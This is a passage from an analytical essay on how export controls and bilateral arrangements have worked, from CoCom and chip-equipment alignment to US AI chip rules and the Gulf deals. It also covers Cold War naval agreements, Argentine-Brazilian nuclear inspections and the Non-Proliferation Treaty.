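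A buyer is much more likely to get a machine if any one supplier country can approve the sale than if all of them must agree. Suppose five countries can supply the machine and each is 10% likely to approve its sale to a particular buyer. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one approves is 41%. If all five must agree, the buyer will almost never get the machine.

Companies in CoCom countries also evaded its controls. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. After the sale became public in 1987, Japan tightened its export law and the US Congress barred both companies from the American market for several years. Members could act firmly because they had a common enemy and most of them depended on American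 protection.

The Wassenaar Arrangement isn't directed against a particular country, and it changes its export control list by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block additions. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have therefore put matching controls on new technologies, such as quantum computers, into their national laws.

### Chip-making machines

The United States also negotiated with other countries over the machines that make advanced chips. Its own restrictions on China were not enough, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other essential equipment. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding that they never published.

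Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The United States then adjusted its own rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The new rules covered more equipment, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Washington had started the alignment, but it seems to have adjusted to its partners' rules as well.

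Chinese chipmakers stocked up on machines in the months between the understanding and the new rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and reached 49% in early 2024. Most of the machines China bought were older models that remained legal to sell. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made with DUV machines rather than EUV ones.

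American export rules bar sales to many named Chinese companies, while Dutch and Japanese rules mainly restrict particular machines. A US House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking equipment from the five leading toolmakers, nearly all of it legally. It found that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had sold to Chinese companies that American toolmakers were barred from supplying.

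Another American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), claimed control over some chip-making equipment made abroad. Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had comparable rules. Enforcement there is therefore up to the Dutch and Japanese governments. Each issues its own licences, and no joint office settles disagreements or checks on exporters.

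The controls have worked best where there is only one supplier. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, has never delivered one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype, which had not yet produced usable chips. If China succeeds, the restriction will still have delayed it by years, but Dutch cooperation will then matter much less to Washington. Suppliers of older machines keep some influence after a sale, because the machines need spare parts and visits from the supplier's engineers, and a government that regrets the sale can stop this servicing.

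### One rule for every country: the AI Diffusion Rule

AI chips are easier to move than the machines that make them. As the United States tightened controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of these chips may have gone on to China. Chinese companies rented others over the internet, which American rules did not clearly prohibit.

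The outgoing Biden administration responded in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The United States could apply the rule to chips from Taiwanese factories because it claims control over foreign products made with American technology.

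The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could trade chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Each of the roughly 120 countries in between was limited to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the ceiling equaled about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington, and a company that met security standards could apply for its own, larger allowance.

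The Diffusion Rule allowed bilateral deals within common terms. Those terms angered governments in the middle tier, including several American partners, and chipmakers that stood to lose sales. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

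### Separate terms for the Gulf

In the same week, Donald Trump visited the Gulf and announced technology deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The preliminary agreement with the UAE would let it import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, several times the ceiling under the Diffusion Rule. In return, the UAE promised to pay for American data centres at least as large as those it built at home, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and the state-owned Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

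The UAE received much better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries import advanced AI chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE must apply, and Commerce reviews their compliance record. State-owned corporations do not qualify automatically. An American export control officer stationed in the UAE works with local authorities to monitor the trade.

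The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise, and the two companies must apply to keep it if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. This is an unusual demand for a foreign country's leading technology group. If it succeeds, Washington will have brought two possible outsiders under American ownership or law.

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export control groups. The category excludes Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States has therefore given the UAE's approved buyers better access than some of its other partners have, without requiring the UAE to join the common rules that usually go with such access. The Commerce Department says the UAE has its own effective export control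 system, and also cites its help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States.

Tailoring a deal this way makes it attractive to both sides but can make it politically fragile. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that the UAE royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump cryptocurrency company, and warned that technology might reach China. Commerce put the July rule into effect without a public comment period, and a later administration could withdraw it the same way.

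### The November 2026 rule

Deals with the Gulf did not address chip rentals in Southeast Asia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but a Chinese company could still rent chips from a Malaysian company.

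The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that chips will end up with forbidden users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their shipments. Commerce can add other countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and a lower export status for any that tolerate evasion.

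A second part of the rule applies everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, remote access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. Sites that operate as a single system count together. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter must be able to show how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use.

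If a Malaysian data centre has 10,000 H100s and rents 4,000 of them to Chinese customers, the rented chips total about 63 million TPP, five times the threshold, so new chips for that service need a licence. A centre that provided such a service before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing future supplies. If the Malaysian centre rented only 700 of its chips to Chinese customers, it would need no licence under this part of the rule.

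The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers can use roughly 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds. Replacing them would take more than 1,300 separate sites of 750 chips each. A single site with 750 H800 chips, which compute as fast as H100s but have slower connections, could still train DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, in about five months, since DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Frontier models now need far more compute, so the threshold would limit new frontier training much more than it would limit matching what was possible two years ago.

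The remote-access rule exempts chips that a company uses only to recommend products or content, as shopping sites and social media do. The same chips could train a general AI model, so Commerce has to rely on reports of how the chips are used, and those reports are hard to confirm from outside.

Commerce also says that its 2023 rules already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre's computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". Companies that believed they were renting out chips legally may now have to report themselves. Even if Commerce is right about the law, a government that has just built an industry around American chips may wonder how long its current terms will last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington issued a worldwide rule, dropped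 it, eased sales to China, exempted the UAE's approved buyers from licence requirements and imposed new requirements on five other countries.

### What separate deals secure and what they miss

Dealing with countries one by one has gained Washington promises of investment from the Gulf, security conditions on large data centres and influence over whom those centres serve. Pressure without a formal deal can also change a country's rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

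Each deal covers one country, but chips and customers can move to another. The Diffusion Rule would have limited this by setting ceilings for about 120 countries at once. After dropping it, Washington found that it needed a worldwide rule on remote access anyway. The new rule seems to apply even to the UAE's favored companies because, under the July rule, their approval does not override restrictions based on how a chip is used. They can get chips through their separate deal, but the new rule would limit what they may do with them for Chinese customers.

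Resale is harder to control. A licence can forbid a buyer to resell its chips, but enforcing it requires checking that the chips are still there, and there are many more data centres than export control officers. Buyers' need for more chips gives Washington some protection. If the total computing power sold worldwide keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, annual sales will be about six times as large in two years. A country that wants to keep up must keep buying, so it will lose a lot if Washington catches it reselling chips.

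That protection depends on the UAE having no other good supplier. Huawei makes too few chips for the UAE to replace its American ones this year. If Huawei could one day offer something comparable, the UAE could change suppliers and keep the data centres it had built, but the American security conditions might no longer apply. Chip buyers turned to Samsung in much the same way when Japanese prices rose.

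### Openly released models

A country outside the deal does not need to train a model if somebody else publishes one. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, and anyone can download, run and modify them. The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open models. The November 2026 rule removed that control.

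Running a published model takes much less hardware than training one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Eight Nvidia H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold it. Eight chips is about 1% of the number at which the remote-access rule begins to apply. A small group that wanted the model for a cyberattack would not need the many additional chips required to serve millions of users.

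Once a capability is released in an open model, outsiders are harder to contain, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Open models are less of a problem for a deal about the next generation of models, because an outsider who downloads today's model still lacks the compute to train a much better one. If the United States and China agreed that their developers would not publish models with certain dangerous abilities, few others could publish equivalents soon.

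Such a promise would require more of China, whose leading developers release many of their best models openly. Singh (2026) reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that American officials have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models and that developers in China are worried. If only the United States banned these models, Chinese companies would lose customers there, but the ban would not stop anyone in a third country from downloading them.

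## Two-party arrangements that lasted

Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972 produced the ABM Treaty, which the United States left 30 years later. It also produced a lesser-known agreement on how American and Soviet warships should behave near each other, which was still in force at the end of 2023. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. The United States persuaded two allies not to build nuclear weapons, and it spent two decades negotiating with China over its exports of missiles and nuclear equipment, with mixed results.

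### Warships at close quarters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. The destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The two sides reached agreement in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to the naval staffs, who kept the talks practical and out of public view.

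Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, a ship may not aim its guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other navy's ships in a mock attack, or shine searchlights on their bridges. A ship watching the other side's vessels must stay far enough away not to endanger them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft, and a 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to nonmilitary ships. A navy with a complaint takes it to the other side's naval attaché. Officers from both navies also meet every year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review incidents.

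The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 tested these meetings. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations against the USS Harlan County over eight days in April 1980. Two more incidents followed that month, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow on schedule but declined the more lavish entertainment, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

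The best evidence that the agreement changed behavior comes from John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, who said in 1983 that it had "worked very well". He said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a yearly meeting, the harassment stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was building a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet one, so he had little reason to overstate the agreement's success. His account also links particular changes to particular complaints, which a fall in the number of incidents would not do.

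The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed and the 1972 rules did not cover. The two governments settled that dispute in 1989 by agreeing on how to interpret the right of passage through territorial waters. In 2016, Russian jets flew within about ten metres of an American destroyer in the Baltic.

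Even so, the agreement does well on all three tests of a lasting effect. Each navy dropped practices the other had complained about, and the yearly reviews continued under Reagan. New technology has not made the rules obsolete, because they cover how crews behave and do not limit ships or weapons.

### The Chinese version

The United States offered China a draft agreement on safety at sea in December 1996, according to Thayer (2012), and the two defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, compares it with the older Incidents at Sea Agreement in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War, but they borrowed much of the older agreement, including confidential yearly meetings.

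| | United States and Soviet Union, 1972 | United States and China, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | The two governments | The two defense ministries |
| Signals between ships | Created in the first year | Left out; both navies endorsed a regional code in 2014 |
| Longest known interruption | Six months, in 1985 | More than two years, 2021–2024 |
| Publicity | Both navies kept complaints private | Both sides often publicize incidents |
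| Usual meeting place of the forces | Seas around the world | Waters and airspace near China |

The 1985 delay came after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Talks with China have been interrupted more often. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The consultation agreement did little to prevent the collision or settle the dispute that followed. In December 2020, the Chinese delegation did not attend a planned session, according to the American account in the South China Morning Post's *US and China maritime defence talks to resume after blame game*. China suspended the talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the April 2024 meeting in Hawaii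 was the first since December 2021. The two sides have met several times since.

Winkler suggests that Beijing may take an agreement between ministries less seriously than one between governments, and recommends that the two presidents sign a new agreement. That might help a little, but China's leaders ordered the suspensions and could also suspend an agreement they had signed themselves. The dispute over what foreign forces may do within 200 nautical miles of China's coast probably matters more, because it prevents the two sides from agreeing on which encounters are improper.

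The American and Chinese militaries also seem to want different things from their agreement. American and Soviet ships endangered each other in many parts of the world, and neither navy expected to drive the other away. Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, said in 2023 that China's leaders wanted tense encounters so that American forces would leave. If he is right, safer encounters would work against Chinese policy. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, instead blames provocative American operations close to China for weakening the rules.

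Publicity also makes it harder to admit fault. An American diplomat who attended two of the Soviet reviews in the 1980s heard an admiral admit that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. A Chinese admiral could hardly say that about a pilot whose flight the Pentagon had already publicized on social media.

The 1998 agreement has lasted on paper for more than 25 years, but it fails the second test because talks stop during disputes over other matters, when the two sides most need them. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 could fail in the same way.

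### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil each had uranium enrichment technology that international inspectors could not fully check, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants in 1987. In November 1990, the two governments announced a common system for tracking nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The following July, they signed a treaty giving up all nuclear explosives and creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, to check that both complied.

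The inspectors work much like auditors. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 left. If inspectors find 547, the plant must explain the difference unless it falls within the known error of their measurements. Inspectors also take samples and install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and vice versa. Most inspectors work for their own country's nuclear institutions between missions, so each country has experts who have seen the other's plants.

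If two neighbors inspect only each other, they could agree to overlook something, and other countries would have no way of knowing. In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil and their joint inspection agency, ABACC, therefore signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. ABACC gives the two countries direct access to each other's plants. It shares equipment with the IAEA and the two agencies often inspect together, but each draws its own conclusions, which gives other countries a reason to trust the results.

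It is hard to know how much ABACC changed. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and both countries were short of money. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), who work for the agency, describe it as the result of confidence building between the two countries, which might have abandoned any interest in weapons without the agency. But Brazil's navy kept developing a reactor for submarines, and without inspections Argentina would have had to trust that the navy was doing nothing else.

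ABACC easily passes the second test. It has survived Argentina's 2001 economic collapse, several trade disputes and, since 2023, the open hostility between presidents Javier Milei and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The arrangement has been harder to apply to new technology. In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant behind panels, saying it had to protect its design. Inspectors eventually accepted a compromise that let them see the pipes and measure the uranium going in and out. Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will be more difficult because inspectors cannot readily check its fuel at sea. The 1991 treaty allows nuclear propulsion, so the agencies have to devise special procedures for it.

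### Stopping an ally: South Korea

South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, began to doubt American protection in 1970, when Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. By late 1974 he had authorized work on a nuclear weapon, and his government was negotiating to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, Burr (2017) uses declassified American records to show how Washington stopped the purchase.

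In September 1975, South Korea's acting foreign minister rejected the American demand to cancel the plant. He said that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing. The next month, the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons. An American official replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador called this point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel the plant.

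Washington had leverage because it was financing much of South Korea's nuclear power program and its troops helped defend the country. According to an American memo in the National Security Archive, American and Canadian credits far exceeded the few million dollars South Korea might lose by cancelling the French contract. The memo also includes an offer of help with the nuclear power program if Park agreed.

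But American officials knew that they would have less leverage if South Korea could buy elsewhere, so they also lobbied the other suppliers. Canada agreed to sell South Korea a reactor only if it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Park's government did in April 1975. A French official said that such plants made little money and that the French government would not object to a cancellation if someone reimbursed the French company.

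Park ended the talks with France in January 1976. According to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, Henry Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow".

*Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports from South Korean government papers that Park Chung Hee dropped his plan to develop nuclear weapons in early 1976, but the CIA later concluded that he had suspended the project only in December. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes what followed. In January 1977, Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea, and he also intended to bring home the remaining ground combat troops. By September, South Korean engineers were again extending the range of an American-designed missile. In June 1978, the CIA found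 no evidence of work on a nuclear weapon itself, but the weapon designers had moved to research on high explosives that would be useful if the project resumed.

Carter abandoned the troop withdrawal in 1979. After Park's assassination that October, Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup and wanted American recognition. He ended what remained of the weapons program in 1981.

Hayes and Moon think Park gave way in 1976 mainly because the United States had shown that it would defend South Korea, including through a large display of force after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers that August. The CIA also noted that Park's weapons scientists had made little progress, which made the project easier to give up. American pressure was still probably decisive, since South Korea's government had refused to cancel the plant until the alliance was at risk.

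The restraint has survived many changes of leader in both countries, but it weakened when American protection seemed to weaken. It also lapsed at times. In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had extracted a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. The two governments loosened the accompanying American limit on the range of South Korean missiles, first set at 180 kilometres, as North Korea's arsenal grew, and abolished it in 2021.

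### Taiwan's second attempt

Taiwan began work toward a nuclear weapon after China's first test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada of the type that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In September 1976, under American pressure, Chiang Ching-kuo, then Taiwan's premier, promised to give up extracting plutonium. The following year, the United States made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory where it could have extracted it.

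Taiwan broke the promise a decade later, when its scientists began building another small facility for extracting plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA, which brought him to the United States in January 1988. American officials then forced Taiwan to close the research reactor.

Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for fuel for the nuclear power stations that supplied about half its electricity in the mid-1980s. This dependence gave Washington leverage even after it ended diplomatic relations in 1979. But without an informer, American officials might not have discovered the second attempt in time to use that leverage. IAEA inspectors were visiting Taiwan throughout and had not exposed the new facility.

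### China's promises on exports

In the 1980s, Chinese companies sold missiles in the Middle East and sold nuclear equipment to several countries without requiring inspections. China also helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. The United States responded with sanctions, offers of trade and repeated requests at summits. Many of the talks concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines among supplier countries. The guidelines are strictest for missiles that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

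| Years | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | Imposes sanctions over missile sales to Pakistan, then lifts them | Promises to follow the MTCR guidelines; joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1993–1994 | Imposes sanctions over further missile sales to Pakistan, then lifts them | Repeats its promise in a joint statement |
| 1996 | Decides against sanctions over enrichment parts sold to Pakistan | Promises to supply only nuclear facilities open to inspection |
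| 1997–1998 | Activates a nuclear trade agreement dormant since 1985 | Issues nuclear export laws; promises no new nuclear cooperation with Iran |
| 2000–2002 | Waives sanctions, then imposes new ones | Promises a law on missile exports and publishes it 21 months later |

*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) describes some Chinese promises that settled little at first. American intelligence named China as the principal supplier of Pakistan's nuclear weapons program for the second half of 1996, just after China had promised to supply only inspected facilities. On missiles, according to a US Senate report, the State Department had told Congress that China accepted the MTCR's guidelines but not its annex, which lists the controlled items. A Chinese company could therefore sell missile parts while Beijing maintained that it was keeping its word.

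Evan Medeiros argues in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002) that American policy was the main reason China's conduct changed. By the early 2000s, China exported few nuclear goods, and all of them were under inspection. Its missile exports had narrowed to parts and technology for a small number of countries, but these exports still helped Pakistan and Iran considerably.

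Medeiros separates changes that China probably would not have made without the United States from changes already under way that American pressure sped up or broadened. He puts most of the nuclear changes in the second group. The first group is smaller and includes the limits on missile exports and the promise to stop new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

The rival explanations begin with China's own interests. After its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, China was isolated and wanted to repair its reputation. Hu Weixing, another scholar of Chinese policy, argues that China's nuclear industry wanted tighter export controls because it hoped to buy foreign reactors. Chinese leaders may also have decided that China would be less safe if more countries had nuclear weapons.

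Another possible explanation is China's entry into multilateral regimes. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 obliged China to require inspections of the nuclear material it exported. Medeiros himself finds that taking part in international arms control forums did more than American policy to create a group of Chinese arms control experts. Those experts then helped the government write and apply its export rules.

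He argues that the treaty was too vague to explain what followed. It set no detailed standards for export laws, and few governments other than the United States pressed China to comply strictly. The promise on Iran went beyond what the treaty required, and China made it when its president wanted a successful summit in Washington. The timing of the laws also supports his argument. Kan notes that China published its missile export law as the two governments prepared for another summit in October 2002.

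Each explanation fits part of the record. American influence is easiest to see on missiles, where Medeiros finds few other forces pushing China toward restraint, but that restraint was also the least reliable. Chinese officials regarded the missile promises as favors to Washington and linked them to American arms sales to Taiwan, so a quarrel over Taiwan could undo them. The nuclear promises held up better because Chinese leaders had come to agree with their purpose, which makes it harder to say how much of the change Washington caused.

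The export laws have lasted, but American sanctions on China over weapons-related exports continued. Medeiros counted six rounds by 2002, and Kan counted 18 between 2009 and early 2015. The later sanctions targeted particular companies and individuals, so the larger number may partly reflect more active enforcement. In 2014, an American official still called China's economy the primary source of high technology and materials for the weapons programs of Iran and North Korea. China's growing industry had made useful parts easier to buy, and a promise about finished missiles did little to stop that trade.

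### What the lasting cases have in common

The arrangements that lasted kept giving both sides something they wanted. The American and Soviet navies avoided collisions, Argentina and Brazil avoided an expensive rivalry, and South Korea kept its American protection. In the formula for two rivals, the yearly gain from restraint (B) remained substantial, while the gain from breaking the deal first (T) was often small. A navy, for example, gains almost nothing by ramming a destroyer. T would be much larger for a country that expects a decisive advantage from AI.

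Regular contact between specialists also helped. Naval officers and nuclear inspectors had practical work to do together and could correct small problems before politicians became involved. Routine meetings also continue unless someone decides to cancel them, though the suspended talks with China show that this protection has limits.

Every nuclear case involved more than two parties. The IAEA inspected Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan, and Canada and France helped close off South Korea's alternatives. The naval agreement did not need outside help because no third country could undo a promise between two navies about their own ships.

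South Korea and Taiwan are also poor guides to how China would respond to pressure over AI, because both relied on the United States for their defense and China does not. Their experience is more relevant to countries that want American chips and protection, such as the United Arab Emirates.

Like the ABM and INF treaties, these arrangements refute the claim that bilateral deals never last. They cannot show how often such deals last, because they were selected for having lasted. The four nuclear agreements that ended gave a crude yearly risk of collapse of 4.8%. At that risk, a deal has a 23% chance of surviving 30 years, so four or five out of 20 would survive. About the same number would survive from a group of eight deals with a yearly risk of only 2%, so the two groups could not be told apart by looking only at the survivors.

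A fair estimate would require tracking every comparable agreement signed in a given period, including the failed and forgotten ones, until it ended or stopped affecting what the parties did.

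## From a two-party deal to a general rule

A two-party deal can also have a lasting effect if other countries adopt its terms. The main producers of a technology agree between themselves, then offer the result as a draft or an example and persuade or press other governments to accept it. If that works, the rule no longer depends entirely on the two original governments. The United States has done this with the Soviet Union on nuclear and chemical weapons, and with China on refrigerant gases and greenhouse gas emissions.

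### Why other countries join

An agreed text makes later negotiations easier, because countries that join late can respond to a draft instead of starting from nothing. They may still prefer to stay outside. In the earlier example of many countries, each country's restraint took 5 from that country and gave 2 to every country, itself included, so a country that joined an existing agreement lost 3. To persuade such a country to join, the founders have to offer it more than 3 or make it lose more than 3 by staying out.

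Trade penalties become stronger as membership grows. Suppose two large founders refuse to sell certain goods to outsiders, and every outsider loses 1 from each refusal. Each small country that joins adds 0.5 to the penalty but loses 3 by joining. The first would lose only 2 by staying out, so the founders must pay it a little over 1 to join. The second needs a little over 0.5, and the third almost nothing. Any country still outside then loses 3.5, so the rest join without payment. The founders have paid about 1.5 in total for a general agreement. But they must also be willing to lose sales, and the penalty fails if another supplier steps in.

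Founders can offer other inducements. Aid pays a country directly. A security guarantee makes restraint easier to accept, because a country with a strong protector has less need for the weapon it gives up. A seat in later decisions requires no money from the founders, but it reduces their control.

A general rule that follows a two-party deal may already have been developing before the deal. The evidence that the deal led to the rule is stronger if the rule reuses the deal's text, or if a long deadlock ends when the two original parties agree.

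### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

*The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021) notes that Ireland and other countries had called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1950s, well before Washington and Moscow decided that one would serve their interests. But the two superpowers controlled the talks. According to an official State Department history, they had set up the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva by agreement between themselves in 1961, and their delegates chaired it jointly.

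The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft nonproliferation treaty in 1965. The talks then stalled, mainly over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany. On 24 August 1967, the two governments submitted identical drafts. They left Article III, on inspections, blank because they had not agreed on it. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said the text was open to consideration by all governments and to negotiation in the committee. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chairman, Roshchin, wanted the two governments to settle inspections and security assurances quickly so that they could more easily defend the treaty at the United Nations. The two governments filled in Article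 III the following January.

Other members of the committee welcomed the draft and asked for changes. The table compares some of their requests, as recorded in the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, with the final treaty.

| Who asked | Request in 1967 | Result in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Move the promises on peaceful technology and disarmament from the preamble into the articles | Yes |
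| Italy | A fixed term, renewed automatically for members that gave no notice | Partly: 25 years, then a conference on extension |
| Romania | An article committing the nuclear powers to specific steps toward destroying their weapons | Only a promise to negotiate in good faith |
| Egypt, Romania | Security guarantees for countries without nuclear weapons | None in the treaty; a separate Security Council resolution |
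| Sweden | Inspections that would gradually cover the nuclear powers' civilian plants | No |
| Brazil, India | The right to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes | No; an offer to share the benefits |

The joint draft was almost certainly a cause of the treaty. Two years of deadlock ended when the superpowers agreed, and countries began signing ten months later. The draft's central promises, in Articles I and II, survived almost word for word in the treaty. Mexico and Italy improved the terms, but nobody changed the basic division between countries that could keep nuclear weapons and those that could not have them.

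Getting countries to join took longer. According to Verdier, the treaty itself was enough to persuade some of them. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco had no dangerous rivals and wanted American fuel for research reactors. Sweden's prime minister had told the United States in 1963 that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly, but that its decision depended on whether West Germany acquired them. A treaty that bound West Germany removed that reason for Sweden to build its own.

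Other countries needed protection as well. In Verdier's statistical study, a country with a defense guarantee from a superpower ratified the treaty at a 71% higher rate than a similar country without one. If an unprotected country had a 10% chance of joining each year, a protected one would have about a 17% chance. Over ten years, the unprotected country would have a 65% chance of joining and the protected one an 85% chance. A large increase in American aid raised the rate by only about 4%. However, Latin American countries with an American guarantee were slower to ratify, and Verdier has no ready explanation. Countries with guarantees may also have ratified faster partly because they were already close to a superpower and inclined to follow it.

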